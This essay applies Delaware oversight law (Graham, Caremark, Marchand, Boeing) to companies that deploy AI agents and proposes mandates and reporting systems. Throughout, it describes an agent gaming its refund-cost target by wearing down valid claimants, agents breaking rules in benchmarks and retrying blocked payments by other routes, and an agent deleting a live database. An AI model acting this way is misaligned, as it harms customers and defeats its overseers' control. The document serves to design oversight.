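By then the legislature had also amended section 122 of the corporation statute, effective 1 August 2024, to permit contracts of this kind with shareholders. The amendment would not help a software supplier that owns no shares. Laster's survey of the older cases is still useful, but his decision is no longer good authority for striking down a contract like this one.

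### Keeping the criteria

Peter Kahl proposes a more general limit in a paper on company law and automated decisions. He accepts that directors may delegate operations but argues that they may not give up responsibility for "the criteria by which corporate action is framed, prioritized, and supervised". He regards this as a premise of existing Delaware law, citing *Grimes* and *Moelis*.

The cases support Kahl's principle only in part. Allen's description of the board's role is close to it, and so is the reasoning in *Clarke*, where the officers would have applied their own view of the company's interest. But the judges in *Grimes* upheld a very broad delegation, and the *Moelis* ruling no longer stands. When courts have ruled against boards, it was usually because the directors had handed over one of their own core decisions or could not get out of the arrangement. Kahl's principle therefore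 goes further than these cases.

It is a better guide for people who use AI agents than the cases alone. In the refund example, the agent's tactic worked because nobody had decided whether an abandoned request should count as a saving. The chief could have prevented this by asking how refund costs might fall without the retailer handling refunds any better, even without foreseeing repeated demands for receipts.

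### AI agents as directors and managers

The law professor Zhaoyi Li would give AI a role in setting the criteria themselves. Her article *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) proposes that AI systems serve as independent directors, according to Heminway's review, *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026). They would always be a minority of the board and have a status "between a human fiduciary and a tool".

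Li's case for AI directors rests on the weaknesses of human boards. Directors may put their own interests first, may be less independent of management than they appear, and vary in quality. An AI director would have no friendship with the chief executive to protect. But someone has to choose the system and its training data, and if management does, the system may be no more independent than a director who is friends with the chief executive. To address this, Li would require impartial developers, varied data and formal procedures for selecting and evaluating the system.

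Li accepts that statutes would have to drop the rule that directors must be natural persons, reserve a number of board seats for humans, and let shareholders sue an artificial director. That right to sue would be worth little unless a person or company with money were liable for what the software did. She also considers the objections that nobody may understand how the system produced its output, and that human directors may give that output too much weight.

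Heminway is not persuaded that boards should start building AI colleagues, and thinks many questions remain open. But she notes that directors already use general AI tools in their decisions, and asks how different that is from Li's proposal. It is clearly different in law, because a director who consults a tool still casts the vote and is responsible for it, but there is little practical difference if the director always follows the tool.

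Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system a seat and a vote on its board in 2025. The country's financial regulator says the appointment broke national law, and the fund now describes it as a pilot, according to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026).

Delaware's plan would create a separate type of company and leave corporate boards as they are. It began with a resolution for the state's AI Commission to draft legislation by January 2026, according to Delaware News. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill of 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would manage each AIC under a single owner, and a state committee would approve each company for a 30-month test programme.

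The owner would have to file a statement of the company's purpose, supply a minimum amount of capital, report to the state and be able to terminate the agent. The agent would have to keep a signed record of every action. The law would presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences a careful person would have foreseen, which would make it harder for the company to blame the agent's unpredictability.

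If the AIC held enough capital, its owner would generally not be liable for what it did. The owner would still be liable for using the company for fraud or for a violation of law that the owner knew or should have known about, and for allowing business that the owner knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose. "Should have known" covers carelessness, so the draft is stricter on this point than the bad-faith standard for directors.

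The exception for business outside the stated purpose would probably not cover the refund agent's tactic. Handling refunds is within any retailer's purpose, even when the agent does it badly, because a statement of purpose limits what business a company does but puts few limits on how the company does it.

The plan is still a proposal. As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). In October, James Comer, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

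Another criticism concerns who is promoting the plan. Delaware's Secretary of State, who would run the programme, presented it in Fortune with the chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* describes the chief executive as the founder of the firm building the programme. Quinn also points out that the draft would exempt many of the records companies submit from public disclosure, making it harder for outsiders to learn from the test.

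If the bill passed, a Delaware corporation could own an AIC. The corporation's board could then put an agent in charge of a subsidiary, even though the agent could not join the board.

### Is "maximise margin" a goal or a decision?

Suppose the retailer's board tells an AI agent to "maximise margin", meaning profit as a percentage of sales. The retailer sells $80 million of groceries a year at a profit of $4 million, and $20 million of cosmetics at a profit of $6 million. Its overall margin is 10%. If it stopped selling groceries, its margin would rise to 30%, but its profit would fall from $10 million to $6 million.

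An agent with the power to drop product lines could reach the goal by dropping them. It would then be deciding what business the retailer is in, which is the choice between bricks and bottles that *Grimes* assumes a board has made. An agent with the same instruction that could only change the prices of 500 listed products, by up to 5%, would be choosing means. The agent's powers therefore matter more than how vague the goal is.

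A court would probably not strike down the instruction for vagueness, since the court in *Grimes* accepted "general management". It would more likely ask whether the agent could make a decision that belongs to the board, whether the directors had bound themselves to accept the result, and whether they could stop the agent. The grocery example could fail the first test. The refund chief's instruction would pass all three, because the agent handles individual claims and the retailer can overrule it or switch it off. A shareholder seeking to hold the directors liable for the refund tactic would have to rely on the duty of oversight.

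### What a mandate should contain

Delaware law prescribes no form for an instruction to an AI agent. The cases and the draft bill do suggest what a sound mandate would contain. For the refund agent, it might look like this:

| Part of the mandate | Terms for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Goal | Cut refund costs by 15% this quarter by detecting false claims. Requests that customers abandon do not count as savings. |
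| Limits | Follow the written refund policy. Never ask a customer for documents more than once. |
| Spending and access caps | Pay at most $200 per refund and $1 million a day. Read orders and messages, but change no other records. |
| Actions reserved for people | Refusing a claim over $200, closing a customer's account, or changing the refund policy. |
| Power to revoke | The operations chief or the manager on duty can stop the agent at any time, and staff can take over its work within a day. |

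The last two parts matter most for legal validity. *Clarke* shows that some decisions must stay with the board, and the casino contract shows the danger of an arrangement that directors cannot end. Omitting spending caps would be unwise but would not by itself invalidate a mandate. For an ordinary refund agent, the law does not require a board to approve even the reserved actions in the table, though requiring approval is good practice.

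Directors should be free to stop an agent that is meeting its target, just as they may dismiss a successful chief executive. In April 2026, the Court of Chancery upheld a board's decision to remove a long-serving and very successful chief executive, according to Hogan Lovells' *Board Authority Prevails Over Performance in CEO Removal* (2026).

The power to revoke is useless if nobody can use it in time, as with the deletion at PocketOS. For actions that people can't undo, the mandate should require prior approval or a delay before they take effect. Software has to enforce these terms and the caps, because the benchmarks show that agents sometimes break rules they have just read.

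A mandate should also name the AI model. The Delaware General Assembly draft would require an AIC's governing agreement to summarise the agent's "structure, abilities, and training", and the owner to amend it if a change made that summary wrong. Ordinary deployers also have reason to review a mandate when they change models, because one that worked well with one version may be too loose for the next. In tests by Li, Fung and colleagues, GPT-5.5 broke limits more often than GPT-5.1.

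## What monitoring must be in place before anything goes wrong?

Directors of a Delaware company must try, in good faith, to set up a system for reporting serious legal and safety problems to them. They can design it largely as they choose, and they can still satisfy the duty if it fails. The leading cases concern human employees, so they apply to AI agents only by analogy. The earliest case is a close analogy because the directors reviewed profit goals and left pricing to managers far below them.

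### Price-fixing at Allis-Chalmers

In the 1950s, Allis-Chalmers, a maker of electrical equipment, had more than 31,000 employees at 24 plants. Its policy was to leave each decision to the lowest level of management that could handle it. The board met nearly every month, decided general policy and received financial and operating data from across the company. Once a year it reviewed a profit goal for each department. Department managers usually set prices, and the board took no part in pricing individual products. From 1956, some employees conspired with competitors to fix prices and rig bids to electric utilities and government agencies. The company and four employees pleaded guilty to antitrust charges, and shareholders sued the directors to recover the company's losses.

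In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* (Wolcott, 1963), the Delaware Supreme Court cleared the directors. It reasoned that the directors of such a large company have to confine themselves to broad policy. Until something gives them cause for suspicion, they may trust their subordinates and don't have to run a "corporate system of espionage".

The shareholders argued that the board had been warned, because in 1937 regulators had obtained two orders barring the company and nine others from agreeing on prices for certain products. But only three directors knew about the orders, and they had satisfied themselves that the company had never fixed prices and had accepted the orders to avoid the cost of fighting them. Wolcott therefore considered the orders "notice of nothing".

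The refund chief's position is much like that of the Allis-Chalmers board, which reviewed the profit goals but did not know how some managers were meeting them. Wolcott's point about size applies even more strongly to an agent that handles 40,000 requests a day. His refusal to assume that every employee would break the law unless closely supervised is harder to apply to agents. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues gave agents assignments that they could not finish honestly, the agents broke a documented rule in about a third of runs. A deployer who knows this arguably has cause for suspicion from the first day.

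The deployer could reply that results for other models are no reason to suspect its own, just as the 1937 orders were no reason to suspect the employees of 1956. This reply has some force, because the rates varied widely between models. But the three directors who knew about the orders had looked into the matter, so a deployer who wanted to use their defence would need to have tested its own agent.

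### From trust to a reporting system

Caremark International provided health care through about 90 branches. US law prohibits health care companies from paying for referrals of patients covered by Medicare or Medicaid, two government insurance programmes. Caremark paid doctors to consult, do research and monitor patients, and some of them also referred patients to it. According to one indictment, a Minneapolis doctor had received more than $1.1 million. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in total. Shareholders sued the directors, the two sides settled, and Chancellor William Allen had to decide whether the settlement was fair.

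Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, narrowed *Graham*. He read it as allowing directors to assume that employees are honest unless there are grounds to suspect deception, but not as allowing them to go without information. Directors cannot supervise a company, as section 141 requires, unless they know what is happening in it. Federal sentencing rules from 1991 had also raised the penalties for corporate crime and offered reductions that a sensible board would want to qualify for. Directors must therefore try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system they consider adequate.

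Allen left the level of detail to the board's business judgment and accepted that no system will catch everything. He thought directors should be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt at all to have a reasonable reporting system. Nothing close to that happened at Caremark, which had a guide to lawful contracts that lawyers reviewed most years, an internal audit plan, an outside auditor and a confidential ethics hotline. Allen called the claims "extremely weak" and approved a settlement made up mostly of promises about future compliance. One was to set up a committee of four directors that would meet at least four times a year and report to the full board every six months.

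The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard ten years later, in a case about the bank AmSouth. Two men running a fraudulent investment scheme had persuaded a Tennessee branch to open accounts for their victims. In 2000, at least one employee suspected something illegal, but the bank did not file the required reports of suspicious activity on time. AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties.

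Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, wrote that directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to put any reporting system or controls in place, or if they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, which left them unable to learn of problems. Either way, the shareholder has to show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Such a failure breaches the duty of loyalty, so an exculpation clause does not protect the directors.

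AmSouth's board did have a monitoring system. One officer led a 19-person department responsible for compliance with the money-laundering rules and presented to the board every year. A board committee reviewed the programme each quarter. Federal regulators still found that the programme lacked adequate board oversight and that reporting to management was "materially deficient". The directors won anyway, because Holland refused to infer bad faith from a bad outcome. Similarly, a regulator could fine a company that monitors its AI agents poorly, while a Delaware court clears its directors.

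### Risks that must reach the board

After *Stone*, a board with almost any compliance programme looked safe, but the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made that less certain. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest US ice cream makers, which had a listeria outbreak in early 2015. The company recalled all its products, temporarily closed every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Three people died, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*.

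The lower court dismissed the case against Blue Bell's directors. According to Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards*, the judge thought the shareholder was really complaining that the company's controls had worked badly, which is not enough under *Stone*. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It looked for a system for informing the board about food safety in particular and, on the facts alleged in the complaint, found none.

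According to the complaint, no board committee dealt with food safety, the board had no schedule for discussing it, and no procedure required managers to report on it. Managers received worrying reports in the period before the deaths, but the board's minutes contain no sign that the directors heard about them, though they did hear some of the good news. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) notes that Blue Bell's compliance with some food regulations did not amount to monitoring by the board. Food safety was a *mission-critical* risk for an ice cream maker, so the directors could not leave it to management's discretion. Paul, Weiss (2019) draws the wider lesson that a board may breach its duty of loyalty if it leaves compliance entirely to management.

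The Boeing case is closer to the use of AI agents, because the board approved a goal and others chose the harmful means years later. In August 2011, Boeing's directors approved the development of the 737 MAX, a version of an older plane with larger, more efficient engines. They gave the chief executive full authority to settle the final specifications and build and deliver the plane without further board approval. According to the complaint, as recounted in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), three people at the meeting said no director asked how the new engines would affect safety. The directors mostly wanted to know how quickly and cheaply Boeing could build the plane.

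The larger engines tended to tilt the plane's nose up in flight, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. In 2016, five years after the board's vote, Boeing changed the software so that a reading from one unreliable sensor could trigger it at low speed. In October 2018 the software forced a Lion Air plane into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in March 2019, also killing everyone on board.

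Zurn let the oversight claim against Boeing's directors go ahead. The company had plenty of reporting, but hardly any of it was about plane safety. The audit committee concentrated on financial risk and never discussed the 737 MAX's safety. Employees could complain to an internal safety review board, but it had no link to the directors. The chief executive's monthly updates covered production, costs and competitors. The directors argued that they had followed the plane's certification by the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. Zurn answered that they had followed it to judge delivery dates and revenue.

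She also found direct evidence that the directors knew they had fallen short. After the second crash, one director reminded another that every board meeting at a different company where both had served had started with product safety. The second director had publicly described safety work that Boeing's board never did.

The rulings in *Marchand* and *Boeing* only allowed the lawsuits to continue. At that stage judges take a complaint's specific factual allegations as true, so neither court found that the directors had broken their duty. Few oversight claims are allowed to continue. The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

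### Legal risk and business risk

Directors have to monitor for misconduct and illegality, but unless they act in bad faith, they are not personally liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risk. Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit* summarises the 2009 ruling this way. Shareholders had sued Citigroup's directors after the 2008 financial crisis over the bank's losses on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit, and Chancellor Chandler dismissed the oversight claims. Perkins Coie (2009) explains that companies take risks to earn a return, and directors should not have to pay for failing to predict the future. A duty to oversee business risk may still exist in theory, but according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009), a claim based on it would be even harder to win than an ordinary oversight claim.

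The case against the software company SolarWinds tested whether a mission-critical risk is enough by itself to support an oversight claim. In 2020, hackers, believed to be Russian, hid malicious code in the company's Orion product and used it to get into customers' systems (Proskauer). Cybersecurity was clearly mission critical for such a company, but the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim against its directors (Reynolds, 2022). Earlier oversight claims that survived had generally involved breaches of *positive law*, meaning binding statutes and regulations, as Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* points out. The SolarWinds shareholders did not credibly allege such a breach. In May 2023 the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal for the lower court's reasons (SC Media, 2023).

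The distinction makes sense because directors may take reasonable risks with the company's money but have no discretion over whether it obeys the law. A board that never checks for illegality is therefore neglecting its duty.

Harm done by AI agents falls on both sides of this line. The table gives a probable classification for some examples, most of them from tests or real incidents:

| What the agent does | Probable treatment | Why |
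|---|---|---|
| Pays $31 for a dozen eggs | Business loss | The company has only wasted money. |
| Deletes the company's own database | Usually business loss | As at SolarWinds, the company is the victim, although privacy law may apply to customers' data. |
| Makes a payment with one signature when the manual requires two | Usually business loss | A company's manual is not positive law. |
| Asks for documents until customers with valid claims give up | Depends on the place | Consumer law may prohibit the tactic. |
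| Gets into another organisation's computers | Possibly a breach of law | The company is now the intruder. |
| Falsifies patients' test results to enrol them in a clinical trial | Breach of law and a threat to safety | This is the closest to Blue Bell. |

Many of the violations that Lee and colleagues recorded were missed sign-offs and similar breaches of internal rules. The threat of oversight liability gives directors little reason to look for these. But a missing signature can hide an illegal payment, and an overseer can't know beforehand which breaches will turn out to be unlawful. So it makes more sense to run one reporting system for breaches of internal rules and of the law than to monitor only the risks that could lead to a lawsuit.

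### A reporting system for agents

Courts require much less than lawyers advise. Under *Caremark* and *Stone*, the board must try in good faith to set up a reasonable monitoring system. Under *Marchand*, that system must bring mission-critical risks to the board itself. Zurn listed what Boeing lacked under much the same headings as *Marchand*, but stressed that this was not a "prescriptive list" and that directors may design a system to suit their company.

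Law firms recommend more than this. Holland & Knight's *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* (2021) recommends that boards check whether their committees' written duties and the company's internal reports cover the risks inherent in its business. Foley & Lardner suggests a dedicated committee or a regular item on the board's agenda. Weil Gotshal (2021) emphasises written records of the board's oversight, because shareholders can demand to see company records. If a board discusses safety but keeps no record of it, a court may infer that the discussion never happened.

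This advice was written with human employees in mind. For the refund agent, a system based on it and on the cases might have six parts:

| Part | For the refund agent | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents and permissions | List each agent, its model, the accounts and tokens it can reach, and what they allow. | Good practice. PocketOS did not know that its token could delete live data. |
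| Action log | Record every request for documents, refusal and payment where the agent cannot edit the record. | Good practice. Delaware's draft bill would require a signed log for companies run by agents. |
| Measures the agent does not produce | Count abandoned requests from the order system and complaints from customer service. | Good practice. The boards of Blue Bell and Boeing heard mostly favourable news from the people they were overseeing. |
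| Named owner | The operations chief answers for the agent. | AmSouth had a responsible officer, which helped its directors. |
| Thresholds for reporting upward | The chief tells the compliance officer within a day if abandonment passes 5%, and a board committee hears if it stays there for a week. | At Boeing, employees' complaints stopped below the board. |
| Regular board item | The audit committee reviews the company's agents every quarter. | Courts expect something like this for mission-critical risks. For others it is advice. |

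No Delaware court has made the first three a general requirement, but the measures from outside the agent are probably the most valuable part of the table. Suppose customers make 40,000 refund requests a day and normally abandon 4% of them, or 1,600, and the agent's tactic raises this to 7%, or 2,800. Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen logs would expect to find seven abandoned requests instead of four, a difference that chance often produces. Chance matters much less in a count of all 40,000. If each customer decides independently, the standard deviation of the daily total is √(40,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 39. The total would stay within about 80 of 1,600 on 19 days out of 20, so an extra 1,200 would be obvious on the first day.

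Sales and holidays also affect how many people give up, so the retailer could have its staff handle a small random share of requests and compare how often people give up with staff and with the agent. That would also show whether the agent was doing worse than the staff.

A small company doesn't need a 19-person compliance department. PocketOS's inventory might have been a one-page list of tokens and what each could do. That list would have been more useful than any log, because the deletion happened too fast for a report to stop it. A reporting system complements the access limits and spending caps in an agent's mandate but cannot replace them.

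### Deciding in advance what to look for

The count of abandoned requests helps only if someone thinks to collect it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer a philosophical account of how people can oversee an agent before it acts. They argue that reacting is not enough, because intervening in each action loses the benefit of having an agent, and someone watching overall patterns may recognise a harm only after it has happened.

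One proposal is for the person in charge to write a *normative agenda* before the agent starts work. It covers the purposes of the task, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations that should guide it where no rule settles the matter, and the conditions for handing a decision back to a person. The person in charge later compares the agent's logs with the agenda and revises the agenda.

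The main example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on them. The leader never wrote down that supervising students was a priority, and she realises how much it matters to her only when she sees the pattern. Inspection therefore helps people discover what they forgot to say, as well as check on the agent.

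The refund agent's mandate already has a purpose, limits and a list of decisions reserved for people. Baum and colleagues would add considerations, for example that a customer with a valid claim should get the money with as little trouble as possible. The benchmarks show that an agent might ignore this sentence, and Baum and colleagues accept that an agenda also needs technical controls. But the chief would also have known from this sentence what to measure. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should postpone high-risk uses of an agent if they cannot inspect and correct its conduct well enough.

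Baum and colleagues' view of responsibility is much stricter than Delaware's. They argue that the person who set the agenda owes an explanation to the people the agent harmed, even if that person did nothing wrong, and they call this *strict moral answerability*. The person may be able to justify or excuse what happened, and deserves blame only if neither is possible.

The philosopher David Shoemaker's work suggests an objection. If a harm was unforeseeable and the person's judgment was sound, the person seems to have nothing to answer for. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply from their co-author Kiener, who argues that the person had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm, which is enough to make them answerable. The reply is convincing for a duty to explain, which is a small burden for a careful person. It would be much less convincing as a reason to make a blameless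 person pay damages, and Baum and colleagues leave compensation as a separate question.

Delaware's rule deals with money and doesn't cover explanations to customers, so a company could follow both standards. However, Baum and colleagues analyse responsibility only for one person supervising one or more agents. They exclude cases where several people share the decision or an institution is in charge, so their account fits the operations chief better than the retailer's board. They also acknowledge that agendas and inspection records can become "oversight theatre", which looks like control but changes nothing. A board that collects agent reports only to have a defence under *Stone* runs the same risk.

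### The refund agent with no report on refusals

In version 1 of the refund case, the chief gets a report, but it covers only the total cost of refunds, the one number the agent's tactic improves. Boeing's directors were in a similar position when they received monthly updates on production.

A shareholder who sued the retailer's directors would probably lose. A retailer with an audit committee, a compliance officer and an ethics hotline has a reporting system, even if nothing about refunds passes through it. A court would expect the board to have a way of hearing specifically about refunds only if they were mission critical, and at a general retailer they probably aren't. The shareholder would generally also need to show that the tactic broke consumer law, because lost customers alone are an ordinary business loss. Finally, the shareholder would need to show that the directors knew they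 were neglecting their duty, and directors who had never thought about the refund agent were careless at most.

The result could be different for a company whose only business was handling refunds for other retailers. Treating claims lawfully would matter to that company about as much as food safety mattered to Blue Bell. If its board had no committee, schedule or report that dealt with wrongful refusals, a complaint would look a lot like the one in *Marchand*. The absence of deaths would weaken the case but not necessarily end it, since Zurn accepted that a failure of oversight can seriously harm customers without killing anyone.

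It is easier to judge whether the chief followed good practice than whether the chief owes damages. Refusing valid claims was an obvious way to cut refund costs, and the chief set the target without arranging to hear about refusals. Officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own area, so the chief can't leave the matter to the board. The chief needed to see a daily count of abandoned requests, though the board did not, and the retailer's order system already held the data for it.

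## When does a warning sign oblige someone to act?

Directors and officers of a Delaware company must act on a warning once they know about it and understand that it points to serious wrongdoing. Courts rarely hold them liable for responding badly, but directors and officers who knowingly do nothing may have to pay damages. This duty is harder to apply when they oversee AI agents, because monitoring software can raise hundreds of alerts a day, most of them false, and an overseer may not know which ones matter.

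### The steps of a claim

A *red flag* is information that signals wrongdoing or serious risk and reaches someone with a duty to deal with it. A shareholder who sues over an ignored red flag has to establish five things:

1. There was a signal.
2. It reached the person the shareholder is suing.
3. That person knew what it meant.
4. That person failed to respond in good faith.
5. The company suffered harm.

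Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board must usually show that at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. A warning that reached only one of ten directors is therefore not enough.

Glasscock (2020), in *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou*, examined a series of alleged warnings. AmerisourceBergen, a large US drug distributor, owned a business that put cancer drugs into syringes for doctors. Manufacturers slightly overfill each vial so that a doctor can lose a little and still give a full dose. According to the shareholders, the business pooled the leftovers from many vials in unsterile conditions and sold them in extra syringes. When staff saw particles floating in the drug, they filtered them out and sold it anyway. The business made more than nine million syringes and sent 82 to an outside laboratory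 for sterility tests.

Technicians allegedly earned higher bonuses for getting more syringes out of the leftovers, according to Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the directors. Like the refund agent's target, the bonus rewarded a result that people could reach by improper means. The company closed the business in 2014 and later agreed to pay $625 million to settle the government's civil claims, Skadden (2020) reports.

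The shareholders argued that the board had ignored these warnings:

| Alleged warning | Glasscock's view |
|---|---|
| A 2006 request for money to expand the plant | This was not a signal. The directors asked too few questions, but nothing in the request pointed to wrongdoing. |
| A law firm's report on compliance, which the audit committee heard about in 2008 | This was a signal that controls at the division had serious gaps. It made the later warnings more significant. |
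| A whistleblower's lawsuit in 2010 | The directors knew of it, because they had signed annual reports that disclosed it. |
| A search of the premises in 2012 | The shareholders had no facts showing that the directors knew, although the press had reported the search. |
| A subpoena from federal prosecutors in 2012 | The directors knew of it from an annual report they had signed, and no minutes showed that they had discussed it. |

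The whistleblower was Michael Mullen, the division's chief operating officer. In March 2010 he told AmerisourceBergen's chief executive that he had grave concerns, and the company later dismissed him. That October he sued on the government's behalf and described how the business was selling the leftovers. The directors disclosed his lawsuit in November, but the business ran for three more years.

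The directors replied that lawyers had reviewed the business and that the board had received updates on the lawsuit. Glasscock wanted to see a "tangible reaction", such as a change in how the business handled drugs, but the company's records showed only reviews. The company's response to the subpoena didn't persuade him either, because a company can hand over documents without fixing the problem under investigation. The directors also pointed out that the syringe business was a small part of the company, but this didn't help them because drug safety rules were central to everything AmerisourceBergen did.

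In his 2020 opinion, Glasscock assumed that the shareholders' allegations were true. The board later appointed a committee, which ended up with a single independent member, to investigate them. It concluded that most of the directors had breached no duty. The shareholders had described the business as an unlicensed pharmacy, but the committee found that it had an Alabama licence. It also found that the audit committee had met about ten times a year and heard about compliance at about half of those meetings. Glasscock dismissed the case in his second *Chou* opinion (2023), and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Cencora, Inc.* (Traynor, 2024). The 2020 opinion therefore illustrates what an ignored warning would look like, without being evidence that these directors ignored one.

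Trials are even rarer. An $8 billion claim by Meta shareholders went to trial in July 2025, and it was perhaps the first oversight claim against a public company's director to do so, according to a post by Yehonatan Shiman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

### A weak response and no response

Directors are usually not liable for a weak response to a warning sign, because the duty requires good faith. Carelessness is not enough, so a judge can't hold them liable just because a better response was possible. After General Motors recalled 28 million vehicles with faulty ignition switches, the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against its directors. They had reviewed the company's main risks and received presentations on product safety, so the shareholders could argue only that the board should have had a better reporting system.

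Laster (2020), in *Hughes v. Hu*, contrasted that board with the directors of Kandi Technologies, a China-based company that sells parts for electric vehicles. In March 2014, Kandi disclosed that its financial controls were not effective, including those over its dealings with connected companies, and promised to fix them. The audit committee then met for 45 minutes in May 2014, 50 minutes in March 2015 and 30 minutes in March 2016. Two weeks after the 2016 meeting, the committee approved more than $42 million of these dealings in writing, although it had discussed hardly any of them at the meeting. In 2017 the company announced that investors could not rely on nearly three years of its accounts.

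Kandi had an audit committee, an internal audit department, an outside auditor and a code of ethics. Laster still let the claim continue, mainly because the directors seemed to have left monitoring entirely to management. The company's 2014 admission made their inactivity harder to excuse, because they knew management's figures were unreliable and kept accepting them.

The directors also argued that the company had suffered no harm, because correcting the accounts did not change its net income. Laster answered that the costs of redoing the accounts and defending lawsuits, along with the damage to the company's reputation, were enough harm at that stage. Harm is therefore often the easiest step for a shareholder to establish.

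In both cases the judge also took missing records as a sign that the directors had not acted. A company that uses AI agents may automatically keep a time-stamped record of every alert, but it will have a record of the response only if somebody writes one.

### Officers and the people who report to them

Laster (2023) held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that corporate officers owe a duty of oversight, rejecting the contrary argument of David Fairhurst, who ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. An officer must make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system within their own area, and must either deal with the red flags it produces or report them upward. Directors depend on officers for information, so they may never hear of a problem if an officer keeps it quiet.

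According to the shareholders, McDonald's workers filed two coordinated rounds of harassment complaints with a federal agency. Workers walked out in 30 cities after one round and went on strike in ten after the other. The shareholders alleged that Fairhurst's department ignored complaints, that he told the board nothing, and that he had harassed employees himself. Laster found it reasonable to infer that an officer who harassed employees had consciously ignored harassment by others.

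However, Laster would not draw that inference for the period after management began to respond in late 2018. By then, Fairhurst had helped to update the harassment policy, create training programmes and brief the company's strategy committee. This work defeated the claim that he was ignoring the problem, even though the company dismissed him a year later after another alleged incident. He could still be liable for his own harassment, which was a separate breach.

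Officers, like directors, are liable for poor oversight only if they act in bad faith. Under this ruling, even gross negligence in overseeing the refund agent would not make the operations chief liable for poor oversight. A shareholder bringing a derivative claim for gross negligence would have to base it on something else, such as the chief's decision to set the target.

An officer's oversight duty generally covers only the officer's own area, with an exception for serious cases. According to Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non-Director Corporate Officers*, any officer might have to report a sufficiently prominent red flag. This exception could matter for AI agents, because their alerts often go to technical staff. If the retailer's head of technology sees credible evidence that the refund agent is breaking consumer law, they may have to report it even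 if consumer law is outside their area.

*Duty of Supervision and GenAI* (2024) applies the officers' duty to generative AI, arguing that executives who report to a board must look for red flags and either address them or pass them on. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that the duty covers AI once a company uses it to manage material risks. The risks the refund agent manages might not be material enough to trigger the board's duty, but the agent is clearly within the operations chief's area, so the chief would have to deal with its red flags even if the board never discussed AI.

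Suppose a refund supervisor, who is not an officer, wrote the AI agent's instruction and reads its alerts. Delaware's duty of oversight does not apply to the supervisor. But employees are usually legal agents of their employer, so they must tell the employer about a fact if they should know it could affect the employer's decisions. Laster mentioned this rule because officers are legal agents too. The rule is stricter than the duty of oversight in one way, because "should know" covers carelessness. But a supervisor who breaks it is more likely to be fired than sued by a shareholder.

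The supervisor will often see a warning first, so the company should decide in advance whom the supervisor must tell and how quickly. It should also protect a supervisor who speaks up. The AmerisourceBergen shareholders alleged that the company dismissed Mullen after he had raised concerns for months, and that nobody told the board about his concerns or his dismissal.

### Which signals from an agent are red flags?

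A complaint that describes what the agent did most closely resembles the warnings in these cases. If a customer writes that the retailer has asked for the same receipt three times, the chief learns about the tactic directly and from someone other than the agent.

A blocked action is easier to misread because it shows both that a control worked and that the agent tried to get around a rule. The agent may try again by another route, as one did with the research grant payment in Lee and colleagues' tests. An overseer who counted the first rejection only as a success would have missed the warning.

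An odd success can also be a warning. Suppose refund costs fall by 15% in two weeks, but the agent has detected no more false claims than before. The savings must have come from somewhere else. Similarly, the syringe business sold more doses than it had bought, though the shareholders didn't list this as a red flag. An odd success is usually weak evidence of what a director knew, because it looks like good work, but it gives a chief good reason to ask how the agent achieved it.

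A developer's published failure rate is a reason to test the agent, and it may also affect how a court reads later warnings. Glasscock did not decide whether the law firm's report to AmerisourceBergen was enough by itself to support a claim, but he read the later warnings in light of it. Similarly, a chief who knows that a model often breaks rules in tests has less excuse for dismissing a complaint about that model.

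A near miss at another company is an even weaker warning sign. The deletion at PocketOS gave every company with a coding agent a reason to check its access tokens, but directors who failed to check would at most have been careless. A near miss inside the company is a stronger warning because it shows that the company's own controls almost failed.

How strong a warning sign must be to require action also depends on the risk. Glasscock, quoting earlier cases, wrote that a red flag must be "waived in one's face" or visible to a careful observer, and that a careful observer monitors compliance with mission-critical rules. A clinical trial company's board should ask questions after one credible report that an agent altered a patient's test result, but a retailer's board doesn't need to hear about one complaint over a receipt.

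### 436 alerts a day

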